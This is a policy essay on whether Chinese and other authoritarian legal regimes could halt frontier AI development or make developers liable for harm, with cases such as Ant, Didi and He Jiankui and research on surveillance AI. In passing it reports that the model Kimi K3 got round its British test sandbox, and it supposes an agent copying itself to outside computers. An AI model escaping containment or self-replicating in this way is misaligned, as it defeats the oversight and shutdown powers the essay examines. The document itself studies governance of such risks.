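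Older articles of China's Cybersecurity Law may be more useful. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, shows that Article 57 has officials require network operators to remove dangers and contain the harm after a cybersecurity incident. Article 58 lets provincial or national officials who find "relatively significant security risks" in a network summon the operator's head, and the operator must then fix the problem as they require. The law defines a network broadly enough that a cluster of computers training a model probably counts. An official could therefore use Article 58 to make a company stop a training run before anything had gone wrong, though that was not the article's purpose.

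The law's explicit penalties are poorly suited to the purpose. If a company neglects its security duties and the consequences are exceptionally severe, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). Yet a company can lose its operating licence for letting people register without their real names.

Officials who wanted a wider legal basis could use the National Security Law of 2015, which allows the state to review technologies and activities that may affect national security. The law's vagueness makes it flexible, but a foreign government could not predict from the text when officials would use it.

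Rules on ethics review, in force since March 2026, seem to cover research as well as public services. Legal 500 describes two levels of review. An organisation's own ethics committee examines most AI activities. Outside experts may also have to examine riskier ones, including systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. A model that a laboratory uses only to design better models isn't obviously on that list. If not, it would need approval only from the developer's own committee.

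### Advice about losing control

The Chinese documents that deal most directly with runaway AI are not binding. The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework warned about power-seeking AI, and the September 2025 version added that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reported. The 2025 version also introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained as a guard against threats to human survival.

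Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a passage in the framework that recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would give a company the technical means to stop its own system. The framework does not add a pause power, which would let the government make the company use the circuit breaker. A government needs both, because an order to halt a model has no effect if the developer can't carry it out.

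Advice of this kind can become law quickly in China. The standards committee behind the first framework drafted a plan for technical standards to implement it within four months, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by September 2025. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. But Sheehan and Singer also observe that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. Labelling fits that aim much better than circuit breakers do.

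A third version, issued in September 2026, focuses more on AI agents and robots. It is still voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), thinks regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that ignored it might therefore have to justify doing so after an accident.

The government issued separate guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists the issuers as the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mainly on companies to assess themselves.

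A recall is a kind of halt, but whether it applies depends on the sector an agent works in, regardless of its abilities. An agent that writes code inside an AI laboratory might count as office software, even though AI that improves AI is one of the main ways people fear losing control.

The Straits Times says the guidelines require developers to get better at blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reads more like a list of research tasks. The section on security contains no penalties of its own, and it mentions "loss of operational control" in the same sentence as privacy leaks and data poisoning.

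Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents are exaggerated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. Officials who agree, like the confident ruler described earlier, would see little reason to seek power over training, because they expect to be able to shut down any system it produces.

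### The general law that China doesn't have

A comprehensive AI law could close these gaps. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work towards one, as DigiChina recorded at the time. The government then postponed the plan, and no official draft has appeared. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The article says China still had no national AI statute.

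It is unclear whether such a law would cover training. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two Chinese legal scholars set out priorities for the next three to five years: freer movement of data and computing power, stronger registration of algorithms, clearer liability and closer links with global rules. They also call for "clear safety red lines" but don't say where these should lie or who should stop a company that crosses one.

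Academics have written drafts of their own, and the most detailed shows how a general law could apply to AI laboratories and still miss the most important models. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) covers the development of AI as well as its sale and use. It classes foundation models above a certain size as "critical" and requires yearly risk assessments for them. Developers of general-purpose AI must also report safety assessments to the government. For serious violations, officials could stop a company's operations and fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its yearly turnover. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, 5 percent would be 500 million yuan, fifty times the Cybersecurity Law's maximum for security failures.

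Article 95 of the draft exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. DeepSeek and Alibaba release leading models openly, so the open-source exemption could exclude many of China's most advanced models from the law. The draft has no legal force, and the government may write a quite different law.

| Instrument | Binding? | Trigger | Reach |
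|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (2022) | Yes | Power to sway opinion or mobilise people | Public services |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | Offering a service to the mainland public | Public services, including questions about how their models were trained |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Yes | Security risks, incidents or neglected duties | Computer networks, probably including training clusters |
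| Ethics review (2026) | Yes | AI activities, with stricter review for some | Apparently research too, mostly through the developer's own committee |
| Safety frameworks (2024, 2025, 2026) | No | None | All stages, as advice |
| Agent guidelines (2026) | Policy guidance | Use in a sensitive sector | Deployed agents |
| General AI law | Not yet written | Unknown | Unknown |

### How Beijing has stopped companies

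Chinese leaders have rarely needed a special law to stop a company. In October 2020, Ant Group's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. The next month, officials summoned him and Ant's executives and published draft rules on online lending the same day. A day later, the Shanghai exchange cited the changed regulatory environment and suspended Ant's share sale, which was two days away and would have been the largest listing in history at about $34 billion. If the leadership wanted to stop an AI developer, it could probably find a legal reason just as fast.

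In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. It barred Didi from registering new customers and then ordered app stores to remove its app, but the millions of people who already relied on the service could still book rides. The CAC fined the company about $1.2 billion a year later and let it register new customers again in January 2023, after eighteen months of restrictions. The state could restrict an AI company in the same way, by freezing new work without shutting down its current products.

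Officials could freeze video game releases without accusing a publisher or proving that a game was dangerous, because each new game needs a licence and they could withhold approval. The licensing authority approved no games for about nine months in 2018 and again for more than eight months from July 2021. The filing system for generative AI gives the CAC similar leverage. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC registered 238 services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. If it stopped registering them, it would hold back new public services, but developers could still train new models.

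Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* reports that officials also made technology companies disable AI functions across the country during the four-day university entrance exam in 2025, to prevent cheating. This shows that rival companies can all comply with a halt at once, so that none loses customers to another. But everyone knew the dates in advance, the interruption was short, and the companies could keep training models throughout.

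China's ban on Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses of specialised computers, may be the best precedent for stopping a training run. In mid-2021 officials across the country ordered miners to shut down. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that July, but was back above a fifth by September because some operators had resumed in secret. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, since it needs thousands of scarce chips working together. Even so, the ban shows that a strong police state can fail to fully enforce an order to stop computing.

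More recent interventions against AI companies have had familiar aims. In spring 2026 the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Officials were keeping a valuable technology in Chinese hands, which is nearly the opposite of restraining it. That April the CAC also began a national campaign against companies that had skipped registration, failed to label AI-generated content or spread false information.

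No public record shows the Chinese state stopping a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe. A month after Kimi K3 got round its British test environment, The Straits Times described China's preparations for loss of control and mentioned no order to withdraw Kimi K3 or retrain it. Officials may not have considered the escape serious, or they may have privately told the model's developer, Moonshot, to change something. The missing record is therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders would do in an emergency, but it leaves other governments with no example to rely on.

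### Whether the rules last

An agreement would need these powers to survive changes in the economy and in China's position relative to the United States. Carnegie's four policy periods provide a rough test of whether they would.

From 2017 to early 2020, the science ministry led AI policy and the CAC played only a marginal role, so there was little regulation to loosen. The filing system dates from the crackdown that followed. In the same period as the crackdown, the government destroyed much of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars, which shows how much economic damage it would accept when it felt secure.

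After ChatGPT appeared, regulators kept the filing system but weakened the rules they built on it. The first draft of the generative AI measures included fines and the power to terminate a service. According to PwC (2023), the final version dropped both from the article on penalties. It also added the exemption for research and internal use. When the leadership worried about falling behind, regulators thus gave up any clear claim over unreleased models, which a pause power would need to cover.

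The NDRC gained influence during the same months. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the final measures, after the CAC, and the order of signatures indicates rank in the Chinese government. New regulations also had to pass a review of their likely effect on the economy and business confidence. An NDRC official has now promised to speed up the general AI law, so the NDRC, which is responsible for growth, will probably have a say in any power to halt development.

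In July 2025, Carnegie left open whether China's technological confidence or its weak economy would matter more. Since then, China appears to have moved towards tighter control. Rules on labelling, ethics review and AI companions have all taken effect, and the CAC has moved from writing rules to enforcing them. But the new rules are strictest about content and emotional dependence. On frontier development, the government still relies mainly on frameworks and on safety commitments that sixteen companies announced around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough.

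China's basic controls have lasted, and the filing system stayed in place even when policy was at its loosest. The scope of the controls and the penalties have been much less stable. Foreign governments could reasonably expect China to keep, for many years, the legal power to stop a public AI service, but they should not expect it to use that power as readily during a recession or after another American breakthrough.

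Dependence on AI may also make halting harder. Singer describes a government plan to spread AI through six critical sectors, and doctors and local officials already use DeepSeek's models. Once hospitals and ministries rely on a model, the officials who suspend it will get the blame for whatever stops working. This is a reason to apply the pause power during training, when nobody yet depends on the system.

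### Other authoritarian states

If authoritarian rulers share an interest in controllable AI, they might be expected to write similar laws. Vietnam, another party-based regime, comes closest. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and the law took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems into three levels of risk. After a serious incident, officials can have a system suspended, withdrawn or reassessed. Existing systems have a grace period to meet the new requirements, but officials can suspend one during that period if they find it threatens serious damage. Whoever deploys a high-risk system must compensate victims even if they ran it properly, and can then try to recover the money from its supplier.

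Vietnam's law is in some ways clearer than anything in Chinese law, since a risk of serious damage can be enough to halt a system. But Vietnam has no frontier developer, so its officials are mostly limited to stopping people in Vietnam from using a model and cannot prevent a foreign company from training one. The law also excludes systems used only for defence and security.

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025 that also grades systems by risk and bans some uses outright, including manipulation and scoring citizens by their social behaviour. The law imposes administrative fines for violations and leaves compensation largely to ordinary civil law.

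The resemblance between these two laws is weak evidence of an authoritarian interest in predictability, because both borrow their risk levels from the European Union. South Korea, a democracy, also has a general AI law that singles out high-impact systems. Democratic and authoritarian governments alike seem to be copying a respected model, and a wish to attract investors who already know European rules would explain this just as well as a fear of losing control of AI would.

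Russia, by contrast, had a national AI strategy but no general AI law by the end of 2025. It uses "experimental legal regimes", which exempt companies from certain laws while they test new technology such as driverless lorries. Since 2024 participants have had to insure against harm they cause, including harm from AI, and the government can suspend a company's place in a trial. These rules apply only to companies that asked for an exemption.

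The Gulf monarchies had even less binding law at that point. The United Arab Emirates had issued a charter of AI principles, and Saudi Arabia had issued a set of AI ethics principles. A Saudi bill from 2025 would let foreign governments' laws apply in certain data centres on Saudi soil. It is meant to attract foreign customers, but it would reduce the state's own authority over what happens inside those centres.

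However, these rulers can do more than their written laws show. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs the country's leading AI company, G42. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its Saudi counterpart, Humain. Either man could stop a project with a phone call. A monarchy that lacks a statute isn't necessarily indifferent to the danger, but its interest hasn't produced a law that foreigners can read.

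China has more binding rules than these states and far more experience enforcing them. Its rules grew out of an older system for censoring the internet, but Russia also censors the internet and has no comparable rules for AI. So these differences match the size of each country's AI industry and its administrative habits at least as closely as they match its type of government.

### A power without a duty

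The United States has less authority of this kind than China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress, each of which would let the federal government block a dangerous model. None had become law as of 4 December 2026. American negotiators who asked China for a pause power would be requesting something their own government had not enacted.

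Democracies can also write such powers into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the Union. This provision is closer to a law against catastrophe than China's suspension clause is, although it too concerns models on the market. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy. Authoritarian governments have no special advantage in writing such laws, but they may find it easier to act without one.

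No binding or advisory instrument in China requires officials to halt a model because of what it can do. Article 21 of the generative AI measures directs officials to order a suspension when the circumstances are serious, but they decide what counts as serious. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law says only that they "may" summon a company's head.

A duty to halt a system would need a trigger that somebody else could check. For instance, a law might say that if two approved laboratories find that a model can copy itself to outside computers without help, the regulator must stop its development within 48 hours and may not allow it to resume until both laboratories have tested a fix. Other governments could then compare the test results with what the regulator did. Under the present rules, they would have to guess how much China's leaders feared the model at the time and how far ahead those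 leaders thought the Americans were.

A law requiring a halt could make provincial officials more willing to stop an AI system, even if it can't bind Xi, who controls the legislature and the courts. He removed a constitutional term limit, and he could remove a testing threshold more easily. But most decisions about AI companies never reach him. Under Article 58 they can fall to provincial officials, and Carnegie describes provinces competing to become AI hubs. An official in Zhejiang, where the provincial authorities reportedly screen DeepSeek's investors, would put his career at serious risk if he stopped DeepSeek's work on his own judgement. If the law required him to stop it, he could blame the law.

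A duty to halt would also make it easier for foreign governments to see when the leader intervenes. If a published threshold required a halt and the company carried on, they would know that somebody powerful had overruled the regulator. Without that duty, they could not tell whether a model was allowed to continue because it was judged safe or despite being dangerous.

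## Whether developers can be made to pay for harm

Liability, one of Tan's two remedies for a race, could make an AI developer careful even when no official orders it to stop.

Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant was careless. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher and she loses her job, she has to prove that the chatbot's provider failed to take a precaution that a careful company would have taken. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. If a delivery robot with defective software breaks a pedestrian's leg, its maker owes compensation even if the company tested the robot for years. Because few judges understand AI, strict liability has the advantage of giving companies a reason to take precautions that a judge might not know to ask about.

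Either kind requires a victim who can sue, a court willing to rule against the defendant, and a defendant with enough money to pay. In 2008, infant formula containing the industrial chemical melamine made about 300,000 Chinese babies ill and killed at least six. Courts at first refused to accept parents' lawsuits, and the government arranged for 22 dairy companies to pay for a compensation fund. Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, went bankrupt. In 2010 a Beijing court jailed Zhao Lianhai, a father who had organised other parents, for two and a half years.

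### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a policy document that creates no new law but carries significant practical authority. It matters more because China has no general AI law.

Most of the articles concern harms that ordinary people already complain about. Nobody may create and use a recognisable digital copy of a person's face or voice without consent, and relatives can sue over copies of the dead. A retailer is liable if its algorithm harms customers by unreasonably charging them different prices for the same thing. A seller who fakes a celebrity's endorsement may have to pay punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Other articles cover patents, fabricated evidence and the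 use of AI to dig up private information.

Article 3 makes liability depend on fault by default. Judges may apply strict liability, or presume fault and make the defendant disprove it, only where an existing law clearly provides for that. According to People's Daily, the court chose this rule because it did not want heavy liability to discourage innovation while the industry was young. To decide whether someone was at fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how far its risks reached, what the developer did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the outcome.

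That list could give China's voluntary safety frameworks some legal force. If the frameworks recommend a one-click shutdown and a developer leaves it out, a victim could argue that a careful company would have included it. But a developer that followed the same practice as all its competitors would have a good defence, even if that practice was dangerous.

When a chatbot defames someone or violates their privacy, its provider is generally liable only if it fails to act in time after the victim sends a notice. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. A user who deliberately provokes the harmful output is also liable. Cheng (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, reports that a senior court official justified the notice rule by saying that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every answer. The opinion has no separate article on obvious infringements, but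 according to People's Court Daily, the committee that approved it would not rule out holding a company liable without notice for ignoring one.

A notice works for defamation because the provider can still block the false statement before more people read it. A notice would be little use against an AI agent that had copied itself to computers the provider didn't control.

The rules on evidence are more promising. A victim rarely has access to a developer's records. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. Cheng also describes a rule that if one party withholds documents or electronic data without good reason, the court may accept the other party's account of what they would show. If a hospital sued a company whose agent had destroyed patient records, the company would take a risk by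 withholding the agent's logs.

### How courts have judged fault

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued its developer for 9,999 yuan, but the Hangzhou Internet Court awarded him nothing. The court held that an AI has no legal personality and can't make a binding promise, and that the developer had made none. It also found that the developer had taken reasonable care, including warning users about errors, and that Liang had suffered no actual loss.

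China's leading judge appears to have approved. In March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature about an unnamed case that a developer had won on the same grounds. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that Zhang praised the courts for grasping the "margin for error" in innovation.

Chinese courts have ruled against companies that were careless with AI. A voice actor surnamed Yin found that an AI product was reading texts aloud in his voice. A media company had recorded him and passed the recording to a software company, which built the product without his consent. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered those two companies to pay him 250,000 yuan. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that three other companies involved in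 selling or using the product owed no damages because they were not at fault. People's Court Daily also mentions a ruling against a provider whose chatbot had invented a criminal charge.

So Chinese judges will rule against private AI companies. These cases were small, though, and none threatened a company's survival or embarrassed a ministry.

### Cars, chatbots and open code

A self-driving car counts as a product, and Chinese law makes producers strictly liable for defects. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang explains in Legal Daily that such machines act directly on people's bodies and property, while generative AI mainly produces information. Courts should consider an AI product's purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had when judging whether it is defective. If a defect and a driver's mistake together cause a crash, both the driver and the manufacturer or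 seller can be liable. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, told state television that each pays according to their share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can separate the shares.

| Harm | Basis of liability | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Defamatory chatbot output | Fault, usually after notice | A provider that fails to act; a user who provoked it |
| Cloned face or voice | Use without consent | Whoever was at fault |
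| Crash of a car with driver assistance | Product defect and driver's fault | Manufacturer or seller, and driver |
| Free open-source code with disclosed risks | Possible exemption | Perhaps not the original developer |
| Escape of an unreleased model | No specific rule; ordinary fault | The developer, if the victim can prove carelessness |

The distinction depends more on a system's physical form than on how dangerous it is, so a robot vacuum cleaner falls under a stricter rule than a model capable of shutting down a power grid. A European Union directive instead treats software as a product from 9 December 2026.

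Treating frontier models as products would still leave gaps. Under China's Product Quality Law, a producer is not liable if it had not yet put the product into circulation, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The first exception could cover a model that escaped from a laboratory before launch, and the second could cover an ability its developers did not expect. The Civil Code's rule on highly dangerous activities might fit better. It imposes strict liability on nuclear operators and companies that handle explosives. If the legislature added frontier training to that category, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but the court's opinion gives judges little encouragement to add it themselves.

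Open-source software gets the most lenient treatment. A second article in *People's Court Daily* says that courts may clear developers of liability if they provide code modules for free and publicly explain what the modules do and what security risks they carry. Shen explains that such developers earn nothing from the code and cannot control what others do with it. That reasoning would be dangerous if applied to leading open models such as DeepSeek's, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. The exemption may not cover such models, since it appears among the articles on intellectual property and refers to code modules. Fang Jianzhong, a law professor in Hangzhou, complained in *Guangming Daily* that the exemption's limits for open and closed models remain unclear.

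### Harm on a larger scale

The court's outline of the 24 articles mentions neither catastrophes nor harm in other countries. According to the outline, the court left out questions on which opinion was too divided. Officials have named two of these questions, both about copyright: whether AI-generated work qualifies for it, and whether companies may train models on other people's work without permission.

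The opinion comes closest to addressing catastrophe in Article 2, which calls for judges to distinguish types of model by how far their risks spill over and how well developers can control them. Article 3 is also general enough to cover a large accident. If a Chinese company carelessly released an agent that wrecked the records of a thousand hospitals, all of them could sue.

A hospital in another country could sue in China too, because foreigners generally have the same rights as citizens in Chinese civil courts. If it won at home instead, a Chinese court would have to recognise the judgment before the hospital could seize the developer's assets in China. Other governments therefore can't rely on liability to protect their citizens unless an agreement makes Chinese courts enforce such claims.

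### What a ruler gets from lawsuits

A ruler can learn things from lawsuits that his officials may not tell him. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for politicians to supervise a bureaucracy: police patrols, which look for problems, and fire alarms, which let people who have been hurt complain. Lawsuits against AI companies work as fire alarms. The government spends little, since the victims find the evidence, and it learns which companies are careless. Lawsuits also direct blame at the company. If a chatbot ruins someone's reputation, the public sees a judge punish the developer and need not ask who allowed the chatbot onto the market.

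But after a large accident, a lawyer for a thousand hospitals would ask why China's regulators, who register public AI services, had approved the service that caused it. Claimants with the same grievance would also find each other, as the parents of poisoned babies did.

Chinese citizens have been able to sue government agencies since 1990, though not over defence or foreign affairs. The courts answer to the Party, and Zhao notes that the new opinion calls on them to coordinate with the internet regulator, the police and prosecutors. Judges who work so closely with those bodies are unlikely to rule against them.

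A ruler can get some of the benefits without the danger by choosing who can sue. In 2021 a Guangzhou court ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical and others to pay about 2.46 billion yuan to some 52,000 investors, represented by a state-backed investor centre, after the company falsified its accounts. China's state prosecutors can also sue companies on the public's behalf over pollution or misuse of personal data, and the legislature could let them do the same for AI accidents. A foreign government would then face the same uncertainty as with pause powers.

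One of the opinion's tools, the pre-trial injunction in Article 8, could in principle prevent harm. A victim can request one, and a judge can order an AI provider to act at once if waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair. The court's example, reported by China Youth Daily, is a woman whose face appears in fake sexual images. Under the Civil Code, such injunctions also protect life and health, so someone could theoretically ask a court to stop an AI system that was about to endanger lives. But a Chinese judge seems unlikely to halt a leading developer on those grounds. Shen says injunctions must not go further than necessary, and that the main worry during drafting was that rules would hold the industry back. He thinks failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, which is close to the slogan that accompanied the loosening of 2023.

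A ruler thus has a political incentive to support liability for small, scattered harms that private companies cause. But after a disaster, he has more reason to take the matter out of the courts and decide himself who pays.

### Prison instead of damages

Criminal punishment gives the state more control, because prosecutors decide whom to charge and no victim has to sue. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The authorities stopped his research within days. In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong reported that he had evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval, which blamed him rather than the institutions around him. That December, after a closed trial, a court jailed him for three years and fined him 3 million yuan.

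Prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. Guidelines from 2003 had forbidden what he did but set no criminal penalty. In December 2020 the legislature made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

Both the verdict and the new crime are useful precedents for AI because they punish a dangerous act whether or not it has hurt anyone. Nobody had shown that the girls were ill. A similar law could make it a crime to train a model above a certain size without permission. Another possible precedent is the crime of "dangerous operations", created by the same 2020 amendment. It covers people who disable safety alarms or ignore an order to stop work when a deadly accident is a real possibility. It was written for mines, factories and building sites, and the maximum sentence is only one year, but the legislature could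 extend the idea to data centres.

The timing is less encouraging, since China outlawed such embryo experiments two years after this one happened. A foreign magazine, MIT Technology Review, exposed the experiment. He Jiankui also wanted the world to know about it, whereas a company that had secretly trained a forbidden model would try to keep it hidden.

So far, criminal cases involving AI have followed the state's older priorities. In 2025 a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers of a companion app, Alien Chat, because its conversations with users were pornographic. An appeal court heard the case in January 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that drivers remain fully responsible for safety after switching on driver assistance. Under the September opinion, judges are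 to punish severely anyone who deliberately uses AI to commit crimes, but to treat innovative research prudently. A developer who accidentally lost control of a model would probably argue that the second instruction applied.

### When nobody could pay

In any country, liability works poorly when the harm exceeds the defendant's wealth. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company is worth 10 billion yuan, and its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing 1 trillion yuan of damage. A precaution costing 1 billion would remove the danger. It would prevent 10 billion in expected damage, ten times what it costs. But the company can lose only the 10 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is just 100 million. It saves money by skipping the precaution, even under strict liability and with honest courts.

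Japan, a democracy with independent judges, faced this problem after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The plant's owner, Tepco, needed trillions of yen in government support to compensate victims. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, far more than they could have paid. A higher court overturned the order in 2025. Governments usually deal with nuclear accidents by limiting what operators owe. American law provides a pool of about $16 billion, mostly from the industry. A 2007 Chinese rule limited an operator's share to 300 million yuan, with the state providing up to 800 million more.

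The threat of prison can give executives something to fear besides losing money. But it adds little deterrence against a true catastrophe, because executives who expected one would already fear for their lives, and those who didn't would see no reason to fear a trial. There would also be no court to try them if an AI removed the government.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for the risk in advance. In the example, a policy covering 200 billion yuan would have a fair premium of 2 billion, so the 1-billion precaution would pay for itself as long as the insurer could check that the company had taken it. Insurers don't yet seem ready to offer such policies. Han Kun reports that China has no mature insurance for AI liability and that some large international insurers have begun to exclude AI losses altogether.

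The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company causes a small accident, courts should also punish it for having risked a large one. Suppose the same carelessness has a 50 percent chance of first causing a minor accident. If a court then imposed punitive damages of 3 billion yuan, which the company could afford, its expected cost would be at least 1.5 billion, and taking the precaution would be cheaper. Weil's method requires judges to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and it does nothing if the first accident is the catastrophe.

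Chinese courts could not adopt this method on their own, because the Civil Code allows punitive damages only where a statute provides for them. Even with such a statute, some of the most useful warnings would never lead to a lawsuit. When Kimi K3 got round its British sandbox, nobody suffered a loss, so nobody had a claim. Only a regulator with the power to fine companies for near misses could have made the developer pay.

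## Whether AI that strengthens control changes the incentive

Chinese police departments buy a great deal from the country's AI industry. A leader deciding whether to halt an AI developer must therefore weigh what he might lose in policing, as well as in growth and weapons. If AI helps him prevent protests, he may accept more danger from it. But he may also conclude that a technology he depends on so heavily must always remain under his control.

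Much depends on how well AI helps a government watch, censor or police its population. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measured this using Chinese purchases of facial recognition.

### Buying AI after a protest

Beraja and colleagues identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide. They then searched almost 3 million government purchasing contracts for sales by 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

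They compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), its security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it more than anticipating it.

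This could still be a coincidence. A factory closure, for example, might cause protests and also bring emergency money that police spend on cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest whose timing depended on the weather. Bad weather can keep people at home, and extreme weather can make them angry with officials, but a storm doesn't by itself lead police to buy software. The researchers used an algorithm to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. The top predictor combined thunder with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, presumably because weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest.

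When they used only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, as one would expect if police were responding to unrest rather than to the weather itself.

### Whether it prevents the next one

Beraja and colleagues measured how strongly unrest in each prefecture responded to weather that favours it. Simply comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less police AI would be misleading, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI than average, the same increase raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

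The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that police use of the technology matters, not just how modern the local government is.

This result is weaker than the one about purchases. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, it is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI that police own isn't random, and a department that buys a lot of it may also be better at preventing protests in other ways. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

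They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. A government that has replaced patrols with cameras would find it harder to give up the cameras.

### What the companies get out of it

Police contracts also help AI companies, partly by giving them access to government data such as street video. Companies whose first police contract followed a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

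Any government contract might help a young company, so Beraja and colleagues compared the police contractors with firms whose first contract came from a non-police agency in a place with as much unrest. The police contractors still produced about ten more products in the simplest comparison. Adjusting for the size of the company and the contract reduced the difference to about four, and in one version it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

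*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a similar loop in theory, in which surveillance supplies data for AI research and the research improves surveillance. It also includes the possibility that censorship can hinder research, an effect the contract data don't measure.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that a ruler who continues to need AI for political control can more credibly promise not to seize AI companies' property. By the same logic, his threat to shut such a company down becomes less credible, which would weaken any power to order a pause, at least over companies that sell to the police.

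### Surveillance for export

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), counted 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. American sales showed no such bias.

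The timing of purchases suggests that the buyers wanted surveillance AI to help control unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it from China in years when their unrest was one standard deviation higher, and their purchases had not been rising beforehand. Established democracies did not buy more in years of unrest, and unrest did not lead autocracies and weak democracies to buy more American surveillance AI.

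The paper's most striking comparison is also its least reliable. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of this AI during unrest, only one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 percent of the time. Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that regimes already tightening control may have bought more AI.

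The export data matter for AI agreements because most of the governments buying surveillance AI have no frontier AI developer in their country. They got whatever control the technology offers by importing cameras and software, which suggests that a government can get the benefits of surveillance AI without training the world's most capable models.

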